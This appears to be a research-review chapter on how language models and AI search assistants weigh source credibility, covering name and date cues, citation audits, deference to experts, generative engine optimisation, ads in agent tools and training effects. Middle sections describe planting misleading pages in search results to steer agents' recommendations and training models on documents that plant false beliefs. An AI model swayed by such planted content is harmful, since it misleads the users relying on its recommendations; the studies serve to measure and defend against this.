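Invented sources show what models assume about a type of source, but real sellers and publishers on the web also have reputations. Early evidence suggested that these reputations hardly affected models' answers. In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) showed ten models pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, then swapped details between them. Swapping the web addresses barely changed the models' answers, even when a model mentioned in its explanation where a page came from.

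Swapping the publication dates of two conflicting pages changed GPT-4-turbo's answers. For one set of questions, GPT-4 wrote pages about things that don't exist, such as a project to edit leopards' genes. When GPT-4-turbo was told that the date was April 2024, it answered "no" to 92.8% of these questions if the page saying "no" was from 2024 and the other from 2020, but to only 20.0% if the dates were reversed. When it wasn't told the current date, it still favoured the newer page, but less strongly.

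Preferring a more recently dated page is reasonable for a question like whether a project has succeeded, because "no" in 2020 and "yes" in 2024 can both be true. It makes less sense when the answer doesn't change, and it is easy to exploit, since a seller can update the date on a page without repeating the test. The Claude 3 models also tended to favor a page with visual styling over one in plain, unformatted HTML. Like the people in Fogg's research, they responded to a surface feature that is easy to copy.

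Later experiments found that well-known names matter a lot when a model has to choose between options. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same content under different names, and asked which was better. The larger models strongly preferred some names and mostly agreed on which ones.

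The models' preferences depended on the subject, as they should. When choosing readings for a seminar, models picked a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% for computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other preferences are harder to defend. Models responded differently when a source's age was written as "established in" a given year than when it was written as a number of years. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. If a model recognises a source mainly by how its name looks, an impostor with a similar name could benefit from that source's reputation.

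Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. The models had to pick one article per event, and most of the larger ones favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices followed the names, and a right-leaning article was chosen more often under a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger. Telling them what to look for worked better. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4%.

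In those tests, the researchers chose what the models saw. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web themselves for products, hotels and research papers. Another model judged which of the user's requirements each search result met, without seeing the result's source. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated the order so that each result appeared in every position.

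All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others, and they mostly agreed on which. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh quality. When a model chose just one of two items, and the item from a site it preferred met one requirement fewer than the item from a site it avoided, it typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. The rate was 2% when the worse item came from the avoided site and the better one from the preferred site, and 19% when the model neither preferred nor avoided either site.

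The 68% probably overstates the effect of a site's name. A site counted as preferred because the models had often chosen its items in these same searches, and its listings may have been better in ways the list of requirements didn't cover. The cleaner test swapped only the sites and kept each item's title and description. When a product appeared to come from a preferred shop, GPT-5.6 Luna chose it 27 percentage points more often and Gemini 3.7 Flash 38.5 points more often. The differences were 20.1 and 13.3 points for hotels, and 14.1 and 13.5 points for papers.

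Models seem to use a shop's name partly as a substitute for facts missing from the listing. When a user asked for a low price and the listing gave none, some models reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, the rate at which Tulu-3-8B chose the preferred shop fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 83.9% to 66.2%. But Qwen3.5-27B's rate only fell from 96.4% to 93.6%, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. A little-known filter company can still reduce its disadvantage by stating the price, the test result and the test conditions, because a model then has less to guess from the name.

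### When following a source is the better bet

A reader who can't check a claim has to rely on who made it, and is often right to. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, collected 220,000 answers from four models to hard multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They added one sentence to each question, such as "A subject expert chose option X", and let the models answer only with a letter.

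When the expert's option was wrong, the models abandoned a previously correct answer for it 41.1% of the time. When "most people" had chosen the same wrong option, they did so 12.5% of the time. That looks like a weakness for titles. But the models answered only about half of these questions correctly without help, and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen the correct option raised their accuracy to 84.9%. A wrong expert lowered it to 30.0%. If experts are right a share *r* of the time, accuracy with their advice is

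84.9 × *r* + 30.0 × (1 − *r*)

With a harmless filler sentence instead, it was 49.9%. The advice therefore helps whenever *r* is above (49.9 − 30.0) ÷ (84.9 − 30.0), or about 36%. Most real experts would easily exceed that threshold on questions in their own subject.

The researchers also described some sources by how often they were right. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer for the source's wrong one:

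| Model | "Subject expert" | Right 20% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |

Gemma and Claude nearly ignored the source that was usually wrong and often followed the one that was usually right. Qwen didn't distinguish between them. GPT-5.4 switched to the experts' answers least often, but it also barely responded to the accuracy figures, and on questions this hard a source that is right 90% of the time is often more reliable than the model's own answer. All four models followed a "subject expert" more often than a source that was right 90% of the time, although the label is weaker evidence of accuracy than the number. Ravikiran and Vohra tried only one wording for each source and didn't measure how often models switch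 answers without a reason, so the smallest figures mean little.

The models couldn't verify an expert's title or a stated accuracy in these prompts, because they had no name to look up, no reasoning to examine and no search tool. The same was true in most of the experiments on conflicting claims. None of these studies compared the word "verified" with a claim that a model could check. An assistant with a search tool can look for whoever did the verifying.

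## Do these cues matter in search assistants that people use?

Most of the experiments so far gave a page directly to a model. The filter company can't count on that, because an assistant may never find or select its page.

### Getting as far as the answer

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, breaks the chance that an assistant cites a page into three parts:

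chance of citation = chance that it searches × chance that it retrieves the page × chance that it cites a page it has retrieved

Suppose an assistant searches the web for 80% of questions about water filters, retrieves the company's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in half of the cases where it retrieves it. The company then appears in 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4% of answers. A more credible page can improve only the last factor. If candour raised the citation rate from 50% to 75%, the company would still appear in only 6% of answers.

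The first two factors can be low. In a study by Schulte and colleagues that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of runs. Ranking well on Google doesn't guarantee retrieval. Martinez also covers a study by Kirsten and colleagues of AI Overviews, the summaries Google writes above its search results. Of the sites cited there, 53% were missing from Google's ordinary top ten and 27% from the top 100. On the last factor, *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), an October study of ChatGPT's web search, reports that retrieval does not guarantee a citation.

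### Two audits, two rankings

Auditors study released search assistants by asking them questions and grading the pages they cite. The grades depend heavily on how the auditors define a good source.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) rated cited sources by their publisher. They gave four assistants 100 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. Each claim was worded six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it. For the reliability of the cited sites, they relied mainly on Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 sites, and they left out unrated sites. They also had another model judge whether the cited pages supported what the assistants wrote.

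| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to unreliable sites | Statements supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% |

The low figures for unreliable sites are encouraging, but the task was easier than usual because a fact-checker had already written about each claim. The two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. Nobody has fact-checked the claims made about most water filters. The method also gives every page on a site the same rating, so it doesn't measure whether a particular page states its limits. The filter company's site would probably have no rating and be left out of the count.

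For *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,996 pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. They had a model score each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after calibrating it on 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand. Two of the qualities resemble cues on the filter page. A page gets top marks for factual accuracy if its claims are verifiable and supported by citations, and for ownership if it is open about who owns and funds it. None of the eight rewards a page for stating its limits.

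GPT-5 ranked first, with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100, and Google's ordinary top five results ranked seventh, with 79.9. The pages GPT-5 cited scored 4.77 for factual accuracy, compared with 4.22 for Google's, and 4.79 for ownership, compared with 3.88. GPT-5's pages were slightly less relevant to the questions than Google's, so relevance alone does not explain its high score.

The two audits rank GPT-5 and Perplexity very differently. GPT-5 had the lowest share of credible citations in the first and the best sources in the second, while Perplexity led the first and came tenth in the second. The audits used different questions and definitions of quality, and the amount of reasoning may also have differed. When GPT-5 used its thinking mode in the first audit, 85.8% of its citations were to credible sites, compared with 69.8% otherwise. But it used that mode in only 58 of 600 conversations,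 which it selected itself, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

One of SourceBench's authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. The paper concludes that a good search tool can substitute for reasoning, because a simple DeepSeek model using Gensee's tool found better sources than a reasoning model using a rival's. The scores were 75.99 and 75.82, which is practically a tie. This conclusion favors Gensee's product, so a reader has more reason to discount it than GPT-5's first place, which doesn't benefit the company.

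### Health answers in 2026

Later audits cover newer versions of the products. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. They checked the cited pages and Google's first five ordinary results for six signs of quality, including a named and qualified author, a list of references, a date and a disclosure.

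The Overviews' sources scored lower than the ordinary results on four of the six measures, including disclosure, and no higher on the other two. The gaps were small, at 0.12 standard deviations for disclosure and at most 0.19 for any measure. The disclosure test was also crude, because a page could pass by linking to a named policy, even if nothing on the page showed who profits from it. Still, if Gemini, the model that writes the Overviews, strongly favoured pages with disclosed interests, the Overviews' sources should have scored higher on disclosure than the ordinary results.

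The researchers also graded the answers against criteria written by doctors, and found that source quality was barely related to the scores. The Overviews scored very slightly worse when their sources had more of the standard marks of transparency, and slightly better when their sources had more institutional or professional authority. Answers without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for answers with citations.

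A smaller audit suggests that users can do little to improve source quality by asking for sources. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews 20 English questions about mental health in June and July 2026. Adding "List your Sources." to the question changed the share of each type of source by at most 2.1 percentage points. Ten sites received 43.6% of citations. Commercial health sites received their largest share, 33.7%, on questions about medication, where companies have the most to gain from the answer.

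Some of the selections had nothing to do with credibility. For one question about anxiety medication, the system selected Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. Nguyen and colleagues think the system was matching similar strings of letters, and warn that a dishonest seller could exploit this by choosing a name similar to a trusted one.

A cited page may have no human author to hold responsible. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran a detector on pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in response to 712 questions, and it flagged about 16% of them as AI-generated. Such pages may well be accurate, but a seller with a language model can produce references, caveats and conflict-of-interest statements in bulk, which makes each of them weaker evidence that a page was written with care.

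### Why an audit can't isolate one cue

An audit can show what a product cites, how often those sources support its answers and how it compares with other products on the same questions. It is much harder to tell whether any single feature of a page caused the product to cite it.

In SourceBench, pages with transparent ownership were mostly on sites with strong reputations, and these two scores were the most closely linked of the accountability measures. GPT-5 may favor pages that disclose who runs them, or it may favor well-known institutions, which usually disclose this. Either preference would produce the same high ownership score.

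Auditors also rarely see the pages that an assistant read and rejected. If 60% of the pages an assistant cites disclose an interest, that indicates a preference for disclosure only if the share among the pages it retrieved was lower. If the share was 80%, the assistant cited disclosing pages at a lower rate than the others. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) makes the related point that displayed citations are not a complete record of what a system retrieved. Google's ordinary results, which Agnoli and colleagues used for comparison, are a reasonable substitute for the pages Gemini retrieved but may differ from them.

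The results are unstable too. Martinez reports that when researchers repeated the same searches two months apart, only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews appeared both times, compared with 45% of ordinary Google results. If the filter company added a disclosure in March and its citations rose in May, it would have little reason to credit the disclosure for the increase.

### One false page in the results

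Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by building the search results themselves. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, generated four artificial webs with thousands of linked articles, and knew which claims were true. Models could search and read as much as they liked. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one plausible but false article at the top of the first search. This is how often the models answered correctly:

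| Model | Ordinary results | False article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

People who tried a sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the correct answers could still be found when it was present. The models did little extra searching in that case; GPT-5 searched or opened articles 6.61 times per question, compared with 6.45 in ordinary runs. All the models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. OpenAI has since replaced all four models in the table, so current ones may do better.

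In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues found large differences between more recent models. They asked each model for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and mixed misleading pages promoting a particular product or service into real search results. Across 264 trials per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the misleading pages promoted, and GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of trials. Four other models did in less than 10%, and four more in 12.5% to 20.1%. The three Gemini models did worst, from 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

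A model can have a low rate without weighing the evidence well. Claude often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and answered from the others, as a careful reader would. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little and seems to have relied on what it already knew, which would also keep it from learning anything new. Claude could also be too suspicious. In a separate test on add-ons for AI agents, with no misleading pages present, it wrongly dismissed a real system called OpenClaw, or its add-ons, in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini answered those 10 well, but recommended an invented add-on in all 10 when misleading pages were present.

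With Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also varied the number of misleading pages and where they appeared. When the pages seemed to come from different sources, one page succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Extra copies from the same source made little difference, whereas in experiments by Schuster and colleagues, repeating a table was enough to overturn a preference for government sources. Gemini may discount obvious copies, but it seems to treat pages that appear to come from different sources as independent, even when one person wrote them all.

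Moving the misleading pages up or down the list of ten results had no significant effect. This is consistent with the Synthetic Web, which mainly compared a false article in first place with no false article at all. The search tools also differed. Chen and colleagues' tool returned the text of most pages along with the list, whereas Shah and Ozgur's showed only titles, site names and short extracts until the model opened an article. Rank probably matters most when it determines which pages a model opens, and less when their text is already in the context window.

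Both studies ensured that the false material appeared in the search results. Their figures therefore measure what happens once a bad page is there, and would overstate the risk if search engines usually kept such pages out.

### Writing pages that assistants will cite

Generative engine optimisation is the practice of writing pages so that AI assistants will cite them, and an industry now advises sellers on how to do it. The practice takes its name from *GEO* (2023), which reported that adding quotations, statistics and references to a source could make it considerably more visible.

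In the test Martinez describes, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each of 10,000 questions, rewrote one of them, and measured its share of the answer, counting earlier words more heavily. The average share was 19.3% before any changes. It rose to 27.2% with added quotations, 25.2% with added statistics and 24.6% with added references, but fell to 17.7% when the researchers stuffed the page with keywords. The relative gain from quotations, about 41%, is the origin of the claim that these techniques raise visibility "by up to 40%". The paper also reports gains on Perplexity, but in that test the researchers uploaded the texts as files rather than letting Perplexity find them.

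The result is real, but it supports a narrower claim than the slogan does. Every page was already in the context window, so the 40% figure doesn't measure whether an assistant would have found the page. The researchers didn't require the added statistics to be true. The five shares always add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. If all five sites added quotations, their average share would still be 20%.

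Later tests have mostly been discouraging for anyone hoping for a simple recipe:

- **More subjects.** C-SEO Bench, by Puerto and colleagues, tried rewriting techniques on about 1,900 questions in six subject areas. By Martinez's account, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject area brought a significant gain, none of them in question answering, and gains shrank as more pages adopted the techniques. Moving a page higher in the context window had a larger effect than most rewrites.
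- **More assistants.** *Think Before Writing* (2026) found that simple edits did not reliably raise visibility on any of three systems. On Qwen-plus they lowered it, from 5.20% to between 2.75% and 3.72%. The paper's own method plans a page as a whole instead of editing sentences, and it nearly doubled visibility on Gemini, so optimisation can work under some conditions.
- **The whole search.** SAGEO Arena, which Martinez also reviews, made systems find the rewritten pages among 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the main text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and about 6% less likely to end up as citations.

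The last result follows from multiplying the three chances. If rewriting the filter page raises its chance of citation after retrieval from 50% to 75% but lowers its chance of retrieval from 10% to 6%, the company appears in 3.6% of answers (0.8 × 0.06 × 0.75), down from 4%. A test that supplies the page directly would show a 50% improvement.

Martinez concludes that relevance to the question and position in the context window are the most dependable influences. The evidence for concrete details that a model can extract, such as figures, prices and definitions, is moderate to strong, but their effect depends on the question. This gives a seller some reason to publish a specific test result, but no reason to make sure it is true, because pages in these experiments benefit from supplying a figure whether or not anyone could confirm it.

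### Cited is not the same as believed

Optimisers count citations because they are easy to count, but a citation is poor evidence that a page changed a model's conclusion. An assistant may cite a page to disagree with it, as assistants presumably should have done in many of the answers in Vykopal and colleagues' audit.

A search assistant may also cite a page that doesn't support its answer. After correcting for errors in their automated checker, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited page supported only 56.7% of cited statements in AI Overviews, with a margin of error of roughly 11 or 12 points. Vykopal and colleagues report higher figures, 74% to 86%, partly because they checked any passage without its own citation against every page cited in the conversation, whereas Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages attached to the statement.

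Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. One explanation they offer is that Gemini writes an answer largely from what it learned in training and then looks for pages to cite. If so, the filter company's page could be cited without having influenced the answer. They couldn't test this because they had no Gemini answers written without web search for comparison.

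A page can also influence an answer without earning an endorsement. When Chen and colleagues used their most effective set of misleading pages, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the promoted product still shifted noticeably in its favour. A better measure of belief is to compare the model's answers to the same question with and without the page, which an outsider can't do with a finished search assistant.

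### Advertising that reaches the agent

On a search results page, a paid placement carries a visible label. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that assistants weaken this protection because promotional material can enter an answer as evidence without being labelled as advertising. They want assistants to disclose commercial influence in the answer itself, and outside auditors to test for influence that matters.

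Advertising also reaches agents directly. When an agent shops or compares prices, it often calls outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Some of these services include paid items in their results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how common this was in November 2026. Of the 101,363 services they could reach, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of these returned adverts in response to test queries. The count treats every service equally, so it doesn't show how often users' agents encounter adverts. It also leaves out services that require a login.

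Disclosure was poor where there were adverts. The researchers checked 6,499 of them for five elements drawn from American and European guidance:

| Element | Share of adverts |
|---|---|
| Names the advertiser | 30.0% |
| States the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Stands apart from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Carries an explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Explains why the user is seeing it | 5.5% |

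Some 42.2% had none of the five. Nearly two thirds of the links also did not show where they led, so an agent would have to follow the link to find out what it was recommending. Many services chose different adverts for different queries, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

The filter page's own disclosure doesn't cover these interests. A shopping service may earn a commission for sending customers to the manufacturer, and a well owner would need to know that too. The manufacturer may not know which services earn commissions.

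The model may leave out the label on even a properly labelled advert when it writes the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that each paid item carry a separate record stating that it is an advert, who paid for it, why the service selected it and where the link goes. The app could show this record beside the answer, whatever the model wrote. The records would also make it possible to compare an operator's declarations with the commission codes in its links.

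The record would still rely on operators to fill it in, and they insert most of the adverts whose origin the researchers could trace. Experiments with "Sponsored" tags suggest that operators who filled it in honestly would lose some sales. Those with the most to hide would have the least reason to adopt it, unless apps or directories refused services that left it blank.

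## Where do a model's habits of trust come from, and can training change them?

When an assistant prefers Booking.com to Expedia, there is usually nothing in its context window to show that one is better, so it must have picked up the preference in training. Khan and colleagues tested one version of the idea that models trust the sources their training text associates with high standards. They counted documents in public training collections that contained both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' preferences, although the models' actual training data is private and may differ. Most of what researchers know about how training produces trust comes from small experiments.

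### A claim without its source

When a model reads the filter page in its context window, it has access to both the 97% figure and the sentence "We make and sell this filter." In training, the model instead predicts each next word of the page, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. The model no longer has the page after training, so it may be able to state that the filter removes 97% of lead but have no way to tell whether the figure came from the manufacturer or from a county laboratory.

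*Believe It or Not* tested whether the apparent credibility of training documents matters. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. Some versions of the documents featured famous people and institutions, some featured invented ones, and some left them out. This made no real difference to how far the model adopted the claim, though replacing technical language with everyday words weakened adoption on some tests. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly.

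A model's answers about a fact may not show how it will use that fact in decisions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports that a model trained on a false statement can give the false answer to every direct question but act on it in only a minority of decisions. A model can also make the wrong decision despite answering questions correctly. A developer who only quizzed a model about water filters could miss errors in its recommendations.

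### Learning to trust a tag

Models can nevertheless learn to absorb some sources more readily than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random string, so that a question about Cleopatra became "What did xyz do?" The experiment had three steps:

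1. **Learning the tags.** The model trained on questions with answers, and separately on definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer was "Queen". Definitions with the second tag never did.
2. **Reading new definitions.** The model then trained on definitions of new strings, some with each tag. This time there were no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.
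3. **Testing.** The researchers asked about the new strings. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag.

The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and described the differences in scores as "small but significant". When they compared model sizes, the effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters.

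The effect grew as the tags became more accurate about which definitions were right, and disappeared when the tags were right only half the time. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition fitted the answers. A source with a good record could presumably exploit this tendency to get a false claim accepted.

The researchers also checked whether the model had kept track of each claim's source. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it answered a question, and the classifier couldn't tell which tag the definition had carried. Apparently, the tag had affected how strongly the model learned the claim, but the model hadn't kept the two linked. When the researchers put the tag after the random string instead of before it, the classifier succeeded, so the source isn't always lost.

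The task was artificial, and one result remains unexplained. When asked directly which person a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

*Believe It or Not* cites this work as the reason for its own test of credibility, which found a much smaller effect. The two results may be compatible. The tags in the first experiment predicted perfectly which definitions were right, while a famous name in ordinary text is a much weaker guide. A name may also add little when 40,000 documents already agree.

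### Web addresses in front of documents

In ordinary training data, the address of the site a page came from is a natural equivalent of a tag. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each site's address in front of its documents for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% because a model trained only with addresses did badly without them.

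A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. The researchers also tried other labels. These are average scores on ten standard tests, after 160 billion tokens:

| Text in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Site address | 56.7 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A topic written by another model | 56.6 |
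| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2 |

Random strings worked as well as real addresses, so the gain doesn't depend on what a site's name means. The model could still have learned that documents labelled with a particular string tend to be useful, as in the tag experiment, and Gao and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. The other is that the labels help the model organise its training text without teaching it which sources are good.

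The addresses also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. It had learned what sort of text to expect from each site. The study didn't test whether it had also learned which of two conflicting pages to believe.

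In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) labelled documents with a quality score from 0 to 5, based on how educational each page was. Scores rounded to whole numbers made no noticeable difference, but with scores given in tenths, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labelling documents with their web addresses reduced the number of tokens needed by about the same amount, and using both labels together brought no further gain. However, the training collection had already excluded every page that scored below 3, so the study compares good pages with better ones and can't show how a model learns from poor ones.

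Labels can also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that training with labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short extract. If that holds for real text, such a model might judge a passage less well when someone pastes it into a chat without its address.

At least one developer has adopted the idea. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on documents that were each preceded by their type, language, subject area and source. The stated purpose is more efficient learning, but Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that this kind of training might also help models judge sources.

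### News brands inside the model

Whatever the mechanism, models end up rating some well-known outlets as more credible than others. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested for this in vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made pictures of six neutral news articles, varying only the name at the top among eight British and American outlets. They then asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

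In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds ranged from about 550 to 1 in favour of "yes" for the New York Times to about 100 to 1 against for the National Enquirer. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model also made a clear mistake in rating the Daily Mail credible and placing it above the Daily Mirror, which the professional ratings put higher.

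The researchers looked for where the judgement forms by copying the model's internal activity from one picture to another that differed only in the outlet's name. Copying activity in roughly the first 60% of the model's 28 successive layers had almost no effect. Copying began to change the answer at layer 19, and by layer 21 most of the judgement had formed. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, showed the same change at about the same relative depth.

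Liao and Cao then varied the quality of the reporting. One version of each article cited named people and public records, while the other presented the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet's name influenced the model's judgement about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. On average, the model judged a respected outlet credible even with poor sourcing, and a disreputable one not credible even with good sourcing.

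The researchers describe this as trusting the masthead over the evidence, but their question was about the news source, so the outlet's record ought to count for more than a single article. The model also took sourcing into account, since better sourcing helped respected and disreputable outlets by almost the same amount. When asked whether an article cited specific named sources, it relied on the text and almost ignored the outlet.

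Shifting the model's internal activity away from the pattern for credibility reduced the outlet's advantage by 41%. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%. Khan and colleagues had little success telling models not to favour any outlet, perhaps because their instruction didn't say what to judge by instead.

### Training on credibility labels

Developers can label sources and train a model to use the labels, instead of relying on opinions the model has picked up by accident. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) reported that ChatGPT responded only weakly to credibility labels in a prompt. Its researchers created about 15,000 training examples with labelled documents to teach models to use the labels. *TRACE* (2025) describes a small model trained to score an article's reliability from its text. The researchers tested it only on sources missing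 from its training data, so it couldn't do well by memorising outlets, although it could still have learned the writing style typical of unreliable sites.

A model that pays attention to source labels can also rely on them too much. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled as coming from a high-trust or low-trust source. The models had to judge whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, state their confidence, and say whether they needed to search further. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence.

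The models nearly always adjusted their confidence and their requests for more searching in a sensible direction. But they sometimes changed the verdict too. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, made this considerably more common in the larger model, even though the reward never mentioned the labels. The table shows the share of confident verdicts that changed after the swap:

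| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |

The last column shows the results of the researchers' remedy. They trained each model on every claim twice, once with the labels swapped, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced the smaller model's changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without lowering accuracy. It had no detectable effect on the larger model. The training was short, with only 311 claims, so a longer run might do better.

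Su and colleagues assume that labels should never affect the verdict, which is debatable. If the only evidence for a claim comes from an unreliable source, "insufficient evidence" may be the right answer. In the larger model, the entire increase came from switches to or from that answer. Switches between "supports" and "refutes" are much harder to defend, and they fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of confident verdicts during ordinary training. The remedy didn't reduce them in either model.

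In Su and colleagues' training data, the evidence refuted every claim that came with a low-trust source, which may have encouraged the models to rely on labels. Such data does little to teach a model that an unreliable source can be right. The filter company would have the same problem with a model that had seen only false claims on sales pages.

### When training rewards following

Developers also train models to answer from documents, and much of that training may discourage them from weighing what they read. Suppose a model earns a point for each correct answer, and 99% of the supplied passages are true. If it always follows the passage, it scores 99%. Suppose a more careful model catches 60% of false passages and answers correctly anyway, but wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. It scores

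0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 97.6%

so the reward favours the model that never checks. With these invented numbers, care pays only when more than about 3% of passages are false. In exercises that ask what a passage says, whether or not it is true, care never pays.

This is a hypothesis about why released models follow text so readily. No published experiment appears to have traced the habit to this kind of training, and companies rarely describe their training data in enough detail for outsiders to check. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a November review, draws the same distinction, noting that experiments that reward following any supplied passage teach a different behaviour from those that require a model to reject misleading ones. It treats the choice between conflicting sources as an unsolved problem.

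Related evidence comes from *Beyond Belief* (2026), which describes a defence in which a model reads a message and is then asked to act on it, for example by sending a payment. The researchers trained the model to decline to act on 249 messages containing generated misinformation. Training on genuine requests alone made a model more willing to act than it had been before any of this training, so such training can apparently make a model less cautious without anyone intending it.

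Search agents may have a similar gap in their training. Developers often train them with a reward model, a second model that scores the agent's work. According to *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), existing training signals don't explicitly assess whether sources are independent or how an agent resolves conflicts between them. An agent that counted five copies of the filter company's 97% as five separate findings could therefore score as well as one that traced them to the same page. The paper proposes reward models that assess both directly.

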